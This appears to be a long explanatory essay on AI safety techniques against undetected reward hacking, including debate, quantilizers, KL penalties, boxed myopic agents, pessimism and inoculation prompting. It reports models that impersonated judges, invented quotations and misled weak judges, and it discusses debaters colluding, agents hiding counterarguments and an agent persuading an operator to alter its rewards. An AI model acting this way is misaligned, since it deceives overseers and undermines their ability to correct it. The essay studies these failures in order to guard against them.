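One-step training fails when the overseer scores a set-up step higher than an honest one. The owner who gives oiling the lens an 8, mistaking it for maintenance, needs better information about that step, which a shorter horizon doesn't provide. Debate can get this information from a second AI system that has a reason to look for it. Farquhar and colleagues compare an overseer's understanding to a spotlight at night. Debate tries to widen the lit area, while a horizon limit removes the AI's reward for acting outside it.

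### An opponent with a reason to object

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two agents, with a human judge. Both agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. After training, the agents can answer questions without a debate.

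"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge who asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. Each agent mentions a fact the judge had not thought of, because doing so could help it win.

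The same incentive can help the owner of the cleaning robot. Suppose a second robot reads the log, looks at the photographs and earns 10 minus the owner's mark. If the owner would give the oiled hall an 8, this critic would earn only 2. It can earn more by asking the owner to compare two photographs of the same white wall, one from before the wiping and one from after. The owner, who didn't need to suspect the lens beforehand, can now see the film and lowers the mark to 3, so the critic earns 7.

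All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They think the claim should be tested in each setting, and began with a very simple one. The judge was a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, and took turns revealing pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels, and 88.9% from six pixels chosen in a debate. The liar had to name its false digit in advance, and without this rule accuracy was 74.4%. The debaters also couldn't lie about the pixels, which makes the game easier to judge than an argument in words.

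### How far a limited judge can reach

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which sorts questions by the time or memory needed to answer them, to estimate how much an opponent could help the judge. Their judge is a procedure H whose running time grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the length of the question.

Such a judge can check a proposed answer even when finding one would be too hard. For example, it would struggle to factor a large number, but it can easily multiply two proposed factors together. When a single agent proposes answers, the judge can settle only questions whose "yes" answers come with a proof that is quick to check. These questions make up the class NP.

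With an opponent, the judge can settle questions that have no short proof. Alice wins a debate of two statements about question q if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where x is her statement and y is any reply that Bob could make. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every". If the number of exchanges may grow moderately with the length of the question, perfect play answers every question in PSPACE. This class contains all the questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

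Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 13 to 16 |
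| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 15 |

The judge now checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. This took four additions and one primality check. For about a million numbers, 20 splits would be enough, because each split halves the range.

Bob could do this only because he knew the true count for every range. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

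### Flaws that neither debater can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested the game with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules, but found no remedy for what they call *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error.

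They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Alice claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob can run a quick test that proves factors exist, but the test doesn't reveal where they are. He therefore can't say which half of Alice's argument is false, and splitting the ranges further doesn't help him. Almost every range the judge examines will contain no factors, as Alice said.

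A judge might learn to distrust arguments of this kind, and Barnes and Christiano don't think this example alone would defeat a debate. They were more worried that they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. The dishonest debater chooses a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for it, then does the same with many more. By the end, the argument usually contains enough false subclaims to support the false answer.

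Honest arguments can look much the same, because they may also be long and depend on every step, and an honest debater may be unable to show that an error would have been found. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or would still hold with a few of them. In complexity theory terms, limiting the debaters' computing power reduces the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to a class called MA, which is essentially NP with a judge who can make random checks, so most of the theoretical gain from having an opponent is lost.

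This is a serious problem when an overseer can't detect a hack. As is often true of experts, an experienced critic may have good reason to distrust a plan but be unable to show a layperson the fault.

### Two attempts at a repair

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras drop the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. They prove that the debater with the right answer can expect the larger payoff even when its computing time is limited. In return, the debater has to write out its complete argument in steps that a human could check, so that the opponent can point to a faulty one.

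For a large change to a program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. The protocol therefore covers fewer questions than the original game.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) avoids the full write-up by giving the opponent an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true, but never has to say which part is false. Alice then chooses a part whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She gains an amount proportional to Bob's error if she has the direction right, and loses that amount if she doesn't. The debate continues with the part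 she chose, and a human judges only the final part.

A simplified version with one round shows why obfuscation stops paying. Suppose Alice claims that a number has no factors and splits the candidates into four ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. Neither debater knows which. Bob gives the whole claim a probability of 0 and each range a 75% chance of being free of factors, which is consistent because one range in four is not. If Alice says that 75% is too low for some range, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, so on average she earns

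0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

Saying that 75% is too high also earns her nothing on average. Under the original rules, she would usually have won because Bob would have had to guess the right range.

The full result guarantees that, in a debate with d levels of parts, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question if she can answer every part she might have to defend. A prover who answers a share P of questions correctly can expect at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η on average, where η is an error that Bob can reduce with more computation.

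ρ measures how fragile an argument is. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. The claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, since a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has ρ = 10. With d = 3, the honest prover is guaranteed 1/256 in the first case and only 1/10,000 in the second, so Bob has to be far more precise in the second case for honesty to remain the better strategy.

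Bob can therefore defeat a correct but fragile argument by doubting many parts a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one, and they prefer to reject both. Bob's computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each level, so the factor is 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the proof defined fragility in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors found the error and corrected the definition.

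When an overseer can't find a hack, the protocol has a sensible default, which is to give a low score to any plan that nobody can support robustly. But good plans will sometimes fail this test too, so a developer loses some of the same surprising but useful strategies that a short horizon rules out.

### Training language models to debate

Early experiments tested whether debates between people or already trained models improved a judge's verdicts. The first studies, in which people held short debates about reading passages, found no significant improvement, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). A 2023 study found that debate helped when skilled humans argued but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and others found that debate between language models helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Another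 study that year, led by Kenton, found more mixed results when the debaters lacked this advantage. Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient way to simulate debaters with superior ability, but a real overseer may have all the facts and still not understand them.

More recent tests suggest that the result depends on who judges and who criticises. According to Kenton and colleagues, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate led human judges to correct their judgments but did not do the same for weaker models. Each person in the experiment judged a single debate, so earlier debates couldn't affect the verdict. If the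 finding holds widely, tests with weak model judges may underestimate how much debate can help people, and we should be cautious about replacing people with such models to save time.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the effects of using debate to supply the training reward. A policy in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve competition-style math problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answers. The judge stayed fixed during training, and neither model saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only for measurement. The judge alone could solve about two thirds of the problems.

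In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, who wrote a short objection before the judge decided. The researchers asked the judge eight times and used the share of votes for the solution as the solver's reward. The critic received the rest, so six votes out of eight gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The baseline policy soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included remarks impersonating the judge or the critic. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the solution's steps. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and the policy's accuracy remained near its peak.

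| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critic's objection | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. Peak accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not decline, because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

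The solver writes its whole solution before it receives any reward, so these are single-step hacks. A one-step horizon would not have prevented them, but debate substantially reduced them.

In preliminary runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers limited objections to between 50 and 150 words, which restored the balance between the debaters but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors in full. They think training with debate will probably teach debaters to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. In a concurrent experiment by Wells and others, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

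Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy to nearly the level reached with the normal judge and a critic alone. But the solver's replies included accusations and text in all capitals as well as mathematics.

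In another test, the researchers used the correct answers to train a critic to recognise wrong solutions, and it learned this well. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. A critic may therefore detect a hack and still fail to get the overseer to act on it.

Mathematics suits debate because an answer is either right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on questions of judgement, but they have not yet tested this.

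### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to establish to rely on debate. Its hypothetical example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, replacing one to two weeks of human work, and sends back a report. Debates assess each of its actions on questions such as whether it is the right next step, and training on the verdicts continues while the agent is in use.

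The developer would have to show that training has made the agent good at the debate game, and that an agent that plays well is honest in all but a small share of cases. That share must also stay small while the agent is in use, and the setting must be able to tolerate the dishonest cases.

Each claim rests on assumptions. The human judges, or the models that imitate them, may make random errors but must not be consistently wrong in ways that debaters can exploit. Debaters must not be able to win with obfuscated arguments. There must also be evidence that the agent is not deliberately avoiding moves that would score well, such as a good counterargument it doesn't want people to hear. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get this evidence, and they don't think anyone can currently make a strong case along these lines.

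The last assumption is that any few decisions have low stakes. To use invented numbers, if the agent takes 500 actions between updates and debate misses at most 1% of bad ones, up to five bad actions may get through. Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that the errors debate misses could form a coordinated plan. They also acknowledge that debates about single actions may overlook errors that are harmless individually but harmful together, and that these might require other methods. A one-step horizon could be one such method, though it would not stop an agent that coordinates its errors for reasons of its own.

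*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more generally to how researchers construct alignment safety cases. Engineers in industries with long experience of safety cases use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers have mostly used them to justify a finished system. On this view, a developer should already be using the gaps in the debate argument to decide what to build.

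### Letting the verdict serve as approval

Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that an agent that acts in the world would need one debate per action. In the discussion of MONA, a reader suggested using such debates to supply the approval. One model would argue for each action, another would argue against it, and a third would judge. The judge's evaluation would be the agent's only reward for that action.

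The commenter who proposed rewarding a model's written reasoning step by step had described a similar design. Two debaters would argue over the possible next steps until the human rater was convinced. One debater might point out that an impressive step rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier, or that an irrelevant step could contain a hidden message. A judge model would learn to imitate the human, the debaters would learn to convince the judge, and the judge's scores would train the approval model. People would keep rating some of the debates as the systems improved.

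The table uses the cleaning example to show what each method adds to the other. It compares oiling the lens with honest cleaning for three possible marks in the hall, assuming the owner still judges the later rooms by their photographs.

| Mark for oiling the lens | One-step training | Ordinary RL |
|---|---|---|
| 8: no debate | 8 against 7: learns to oil | 8 + 36 = 44 against 35: learns to oil |
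| 6: the critic calls it a waste of time | 6 against 7: learns not to | 6 + 36 = 42 against 35: learns to oil |
| 0: the critic reveals the film | 0 against 7: learns not to | 0 + 36 = 36 against 35: learns to oil |

Debate corrects the mark of 8, which one-step training can't correct by itself. Because the horizon is short, the critic doesn't have to find the hack. It only has to convince the owner that wiping is less useful than sweeping. Under ordinary RL, the critic would also have to expose the dust in the later rooms, because even a mark of 0 for the hall is not enough to prevent the hack.

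Debate also addresses the problem with basing approval on prediction markets, where a trader who spots a hack can profit without revealing it. In a debate, a critic is rewarded for exposing the hack, so the overseer is less likely to foresee a high reward without foreseeing the dishonest way the agent will earn it.

Debate might also recover some of the capability lost to a short horizon, because an agent could defend a good step whose value the overseer had missed. Irving and colleagues observe that even a novice can judge a brilliant move in Go if two strong programs play the game out from there. But approval must not depend on later results, so these debaters would have to argue from predictions instead.

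Another obstacle is the amount of text that debate requires. The reader who suggested the design imagined actions of about 10 tokens and debates of 10,000, so judging would take a thousand times as much text as acting. If a step contained 100 such actions, the ratio would fall to ten. Shah replied that an agent weak enough to need training on such simple tasks doesn't need debate, since an ordinary human overseer or perhaps a language model would be enough.

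### Persuasion and collusion

A persuadable judge is still a weakness in the combined design, because a debate gives the agent's side more chances to win approval by rhetoric. The risk is greater if the agent defends its own actions. In Kenton and colleagues' version with a reply, the solution and the reply received the same reward, so training could favour a bad solution that the solver had learned to defend well, which would be a small multi-step hack inside the debate. Leaving out the reply would prevent this, but replies helped the weakest judge. Irving and colleagues considered using a different agent for every statement, so that no agent has a reason to defend an earlier agent's lie. They warned that judging single statements in the middle of a debate may be much harder than deciding who won.

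The debaters could also collude. Within one debate they would gain nothing by it, because their rewards always add up to the same total. But Irving and colleagues point out that a debater able to tamper with the scoring could let both sides win. A shared goal could also lead to collusion. If the agent, the critic and the judge are copies of one model that cares about all its copies' rewards, it loses nothing when the critic stays silent, because the combined reward is the same either way. Training would still reward the critic for speaking up, but only if the critic sometimes did so. Buhl and colleagues therefore want evidence that models are not avoiding moves that would raise their reward. They also worry that a model standing in for the human judge might misrepresent human judgement to help the system in training.

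A critic from a different source would have less incentive to collude. However, in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, using a fixed outside model as the critic worked no better than training without a critic. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. Two separate models could be trained together, but this would double the memory needed, and nobody appears to have tested whether it makes collusion less likely.

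## Which other limits work without detection?

Debate still depends on somebody noticing what is wrong with an action. Several other methods, like a short horizon, limit the agent even if nobody recognises the hack. They differ in what they restrict, what they guarantee and what the overseer must know to set them up.

The simplest limit is to keep dangerous actions out of reach. Farquhar and colleagues give as examples a system that manages a data centre within a safe range of settings and a computer-using agent that can't fully delete a file. These limits work whatever the agent is planning, but only if the designers know which actions are dangerous and the agent has few other ways to get the same result. For example, an agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it.

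### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed *quantilizers* in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. At q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q shrinks it approaches an agent that always takes whichever action a person might take that has the highest expected reward.

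Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to one. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

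expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the trusted distribution) / q.

For example, suppose the trusted distribution causes a disaster in one decision out of a million, and q = 0.01. The quantilizer then causes a disaster in at most 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001 of its decisions, or one in ten thousand.

The overseer doesn't have to know what the disaster would look like. The bound also doesn't depend on how much reward the disaster would earn, an advantage quantilizers share with one-step training. However, the bound only helps against hacks whose probability under the trusted distribution is small compared with q.

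*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a small example in which a language model can give three answers to a prompt and the reward mixes true quality with a spurious feature.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A maximizer always chooses the hack. A quantilizer's choice depends on q, and we can work out the results from the same numbers.

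| Method | How often it hacks | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

At q = 0.5 the quantilizer is nearly as good as a model that always gives the good answer, but at q = 0.02 the hack fills the top fraction and the quantilizer is no better than a maximizer. An overseer who can't detect the hack sees only that the average reward keeps rising as q falls, so they have to choose q using some other estimate of how often the trusted distribution produces the hack.

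How to train a large model to behave this way is also an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. One approximation is to draw n answers from the trusted model and return the one with the highest reward. The returned answer can be harmful only if at least one of the n is harmful, so harm is at most n times as likely as with a single answer, and n = 100 gives the same bound as q = 0.01. This is easy with short answers, but a cleaning robot can't clean the flat a hundred times and keep the best result, so it would need a way to predict the rewards.

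### Quantilizing a long plan

The guarantee weakens as an agent makes more decisions. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions, each with up to a one in ten thousand chance of disaster, can expect up to one disaster. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Quantilizing a whole plan limits a multi-step hack more tightly than quantilizing each step. Suppose the trusted cleaner oils the lens on one afternoon in a thousand and, after oiling it, skips the dusting one time in a thousand. The complete hack then has a base rate of one in a million. If the robot quantilizes whole afternoons with q = 0.01, it carries out the hack on at most one afternoon in ten thousand. If it instead quantilizes each of the two decisions with q = 0.01, each can become a hundred times as likely, so the bound is 1/10 × 1/10, or one afternoon in a hundred. With more steps,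 the per-step bound soon becomes useless.

Quantilizing whole plans is therefore safer, but there are far more plans to consider, and the designers need a trusted distribution over them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to step-by-step decision problems, assuming a form of independence between costs. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the computation need not be much harder than ordinary optimization.

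Quantilization can help with a problem that concerned Filan and Lindner, in which an agent hands its work to another optimizer. An agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will tend not to do this if such delegation is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. This would not help much if the distribution came from managers, who delegate often.

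### Hidden harms and hidden benefits

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the guarantee is worth having. Carey splits the agent's true performance into an explicit reward U, which the agent is given, and an implicit reward I, which it is not. The designers assume that the demonstrations are adequate, meaning that their average implicit reward is at least −k for some known k. In Taylor's original setting, where I is never positive, a q-quantilizer's true performance is at least

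E[U] − k/q,

where E[U] is its own average explicit reward. No other strategy that stays equally close to the demonstrations has a better guarantee. A strategy that may take an action the demonstrations never contain has no guarantee at all, because all of the hidden harm could lie in that action.

The ceiling on I matters because a large hidden benefit may offset serious harm in the human cleaner's average implicit reward, making the average look fine. Suppose the cleaner sometimes notices a gas leak, which is worth a great deal but earns no marks. A quantilizer that ranks afternoons by their marks could drop the afternoons with this benefit and keep those with the harm. Carey shows that if hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full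 optimization rather than quantilizing.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three small simulated tasks with faulty rewards. Each quantilizer learned to imitate only the human demonstrations that scored highest on the faulty reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Faulty reward | What the ordinary RL agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
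| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Play video pinball | 380 | Game score, including a banned trick | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers had better true performance than the RL agent in all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, so these results don't follow the theory closely. Carey notes that the quantilizers only approximated ideal ones because they learned from a limited sample of human play.

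### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

Developers already use a softer limit when they train chatbots on human ratings. They subtract a penalty that grows as the trained policy π moves away from the starting policy π₀, and maximize

E[reward] − β D(π‖π₀), where D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. D is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, measured in *nats* when the logarithms are natural, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward is fairly accurate for the kinds of output the starting policy produces, so a policy that stays close to it won't produce outputs where the reward is badly wrong.

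The best policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(reward / β). In the example with three answers, the policy at β = 0.05 hacks about 5% of the time and has an average quality of 0.86, which is better than the starting model. At β = 0.01, it hacks 23% of the time and quality falls to 0.78. At β = 0.001, it nearly always hacks. A moderate penalty therefore helps a good deal, but only if someone knows which values of β are moderate.

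An overseer can't choose the right β for a hack that nobody has detected, because it depends on the gain from the hack, which the overseer doesn't know. Suppose the trusted robot oils its lens and skips the dusting on one afternoon in a thousand, which earns 42 marks, and cleans honestly on the others, which earns 35. With β = 2, training leads to hacking on about 3% of afternoons. If the hack gained 14 marks over honest cleaning instead of 7, the same β would lead to hacking on about half of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would hack on at most one afternoon in ten in either case.

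Distance from the starting policy is also a poor measure of danger. In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives the good answer is 0.71 nats from the starting policy, and so is one that always gives the mediocre answer. Raising the hack's share from 2% to 20% moves the policy only 0.30 nats if the other two answers shrink in proportion. A policy that hacks one time in five can therefore be closer to the starting policy than one that always gives the good answer.

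Wahi makes the same point more generally. A policy may move far in a direction where the evaluator is accurate, while a small change can concentrate probability on a nearby exploit. A limit on distance may therefore give little protection, as picking the best of n samples shows. Wahi cites a proof that this method moves the policy by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100. But a hundred samples from the three-answer model contain at least one hack 87% of the time, and the method always selects a hack when there is one.

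A multi-step hack can add little KL divergence because most of its steps look ordinary. One unusual action with a base rate of one in a thousand adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, while a harmless change of style that adds 0.1 nats at each of 100 steps adds 10 nats in total.

Regularization is the general name for such penalties. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to help in the short term but eventually stop working, because it depends too much on someone detecting when reward hacking happens.

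### Rare but enormous errors

Even a very strong KL penalty can fail if the reward is sometimes wrong by a huge amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if very large values are much more common than an exponential curve would predict. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. That policy's true utility may be no higher than the starting policy's.

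Such a policy behaves normally except that it very occasionally produces an output with an enormous error. To add at least 10 to the average reward with errors of size t, it has to produce them at least 10/t of the time. The table gives the resulting distance in nats for two invented kinds of error. The starting policy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

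| Size of the error | How often it must occur | Distance, heavy tail | Distance, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the penalty falls almost to zero as the policy looks for larger and rarer errors. With a light tail, it stays at about 10 nats, so the policy can't gain from these errors without a penalty. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets true utility grow without limit.

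The same work also applies to quantilizers, which essentially pick at random among outputs above a reward threshold. It proves that if the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually yields outputs whose true utility is no better than average. The quantilizer's bound on harm still holds, but in that case a very small q would add risk without any benefit.

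The team tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The team also searched for sequences with very high reward. Using the best one 1% of the time would have taken about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so the search found no way to reach an enormous score with few nats.

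This is mildly encouraging, but Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are probably not independent of utility, so their reassuring theorem may not apply. They also think that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed. They prove that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but not that training will find one, which depends on how training proceeds.

Giving the reward an upper and a lower limit rules out the catastrophic case. A mark out of ten can never be wrong by a million, but a reward based on profit has no such limit. The cleaning robot's hack doesn't need a heavy tail, so it still works with marks between 0 and 10.

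### A short horizon behind a locked door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) combines a limited horizon with a physical barrier to address the worry that a sufficiently capable agent would take control of whatever supplies its reward. Its agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), maximizes only the reward within the current episode. A human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room, and opening the door ends the episode.

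The barrier is needed because an episode can be long enough for the agent to affect the outside world in a way that changes its reward before the episode ends. For example, the agent could persuade the operator to send an email that hires somebody to alter the reward records. If this would raise its reward an hour later, in the same episode, an agent that optimizes the whole episode has a reason to do it. With the door shut, nothing outside can affect the rewards the operator gives until the episode is over, and later rewards don't count toward the agent's objective. The barrier would not be enough without the short horizon, since the agent could plan for what happens after the door opens.

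Unlike one-step training, BoMAI optimizes over every step inside the episode, so it gets full credit for set-up steps that pay off before the door opens. A BoMAI agent cleaning a sealed flat would still learn to oil its lens. It could also win the operator's trust with easy answers and then get high marks for a wrong one. One-step training gives no credit for such preparation, but it allows an action to affect the outside world as long as it looks good to the overseer.

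The guarantee is that, in the limit of learning, the agent becomes indifferent to gaining outside power. This covers little of the agent's early behavior, and the full algorithm is intractable. Its designers hope that the safety features will carry over to practical systems.

The overseer needs a barrier that holds, but doesn't need to understand the agent's plans. The separation between OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 evaluation failed. Most commercial agents could not work in a sealed room anyway, because their job is to send emails, change code or buy things during the episode.

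### Pessimism with a mentor

A *pessimistic agent* considers several models of its environment that fit what it has seen. It judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result for it, and leaves the decision to a mentor, usually a person, when even its best plan looks bad on that basis. If one of the models is correct, the agent's estimate is never higher than the true expected reward.

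Suppose a pessimistic robot has never seen an oily lens. One of its models predicts that the photographs will look clean and the robot will earn 42 for the afternoon. Another predicts that the owner will notice the film and give nothing for the other four rooms, leaving a total of 6. Honest cleaning earns 35 in both models. The robot compares 35 with 6 and cleans honestly.

This protection doesn't require anyone to detect the hack, but it may not last. If the robot oils its lens by accident and the marks come to 42, the second model no longer fits the evidence, and the worst remaining prediction may be 42. An undetected hack earns a high reward, so once the agent has seen it work, pessimism about the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid it. Pessimism is better suited to preventing a first occurrence, particularly of something drastic that the mentor has never done.

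The overseer has to supply a safe mentor and a set of models that includes the true one. The agent will be overconfident if it is not pessimistic enough and considers very few models, and it will ask the mentor about everything if it is so pessimistic that it takes every conceivable disaster seriously.

### Accepting the hack and limiting the damage

*Inoculation prompting*, which dates from 2025, assumes that training will reward some hacks anyway. During training, developers add an instruction that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when they deploy the model. The idea is that a model that games a test because it was told to is less likely to become generally dishonest than one that does so against its instructions.

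The owner of the cleaning robot could tell it during training that it is fine to do whatever gets the best photographs. The robot would still learn to oil its lens, because that earns a reward of 42 rather than 35. The owner would hope that it doesn't also learn that deceiving people is acceptable, and that it cleans properly once the instruction is removed.

This limits the spread of a hack to other behaviour but doesn't prevent the hack itself. It also requires some idea of what to permit. An instruction that names one trick may do little about another. A broader instruction could cover hacks that nobody has thought of, but it risks encouraging more of them in training. If the model keeps hacking after the instruction is removed, an overseer who couldn't detect the hack during training probably won't notice it once the model is in use.

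### How the methods compare

The table lists these methods alongside horizon limits, approval and debate. The guarantees hold only under the assumptions given above and in earlier sections.

| Method | What it restricts | What it guarantees | What the overseer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step horizon | Which rewards reinforce an action | No incentive from later rewards to take a set-up step | How long a step can safely be |
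| Forward-looking approval | Which preparation earns credit | Nothing by itself; needs a short horizon | Which actions seem useful, without seeing the results |
| Debate | Which claims survive criticism | Honest answers win, under strong assumptions about judge and debaters | How to judge the final dispute |
| Quantilizer | How much likelier any action can become | Expected harm at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's | That the trusted distribution rarely does serious harm |
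| KL penalty | Average distance from the starting policy | Good results only for well-behaved errors | How large a penalty outweighs the gain from a hack |
| Boxed myopic agent | Influence on the outside world during an episode | No interest in outside power, in the limit | That the barrier holds |
| Pessimistic agent | Plans that some plausible model rates badly | Never overestimates a plan's reward, if a correct model is included | A safe mentor and a wide enough set of models |
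| Inoculation prompting | How far a learned hack spreads | No guarantee | Roughly what kinds of hack to permit |

No published experiment seems to test these methods against the same hack, so it is too early to say which works best. The code for the camera grid and Carey's three tasks is public, so a first comparison would take fairly little work.

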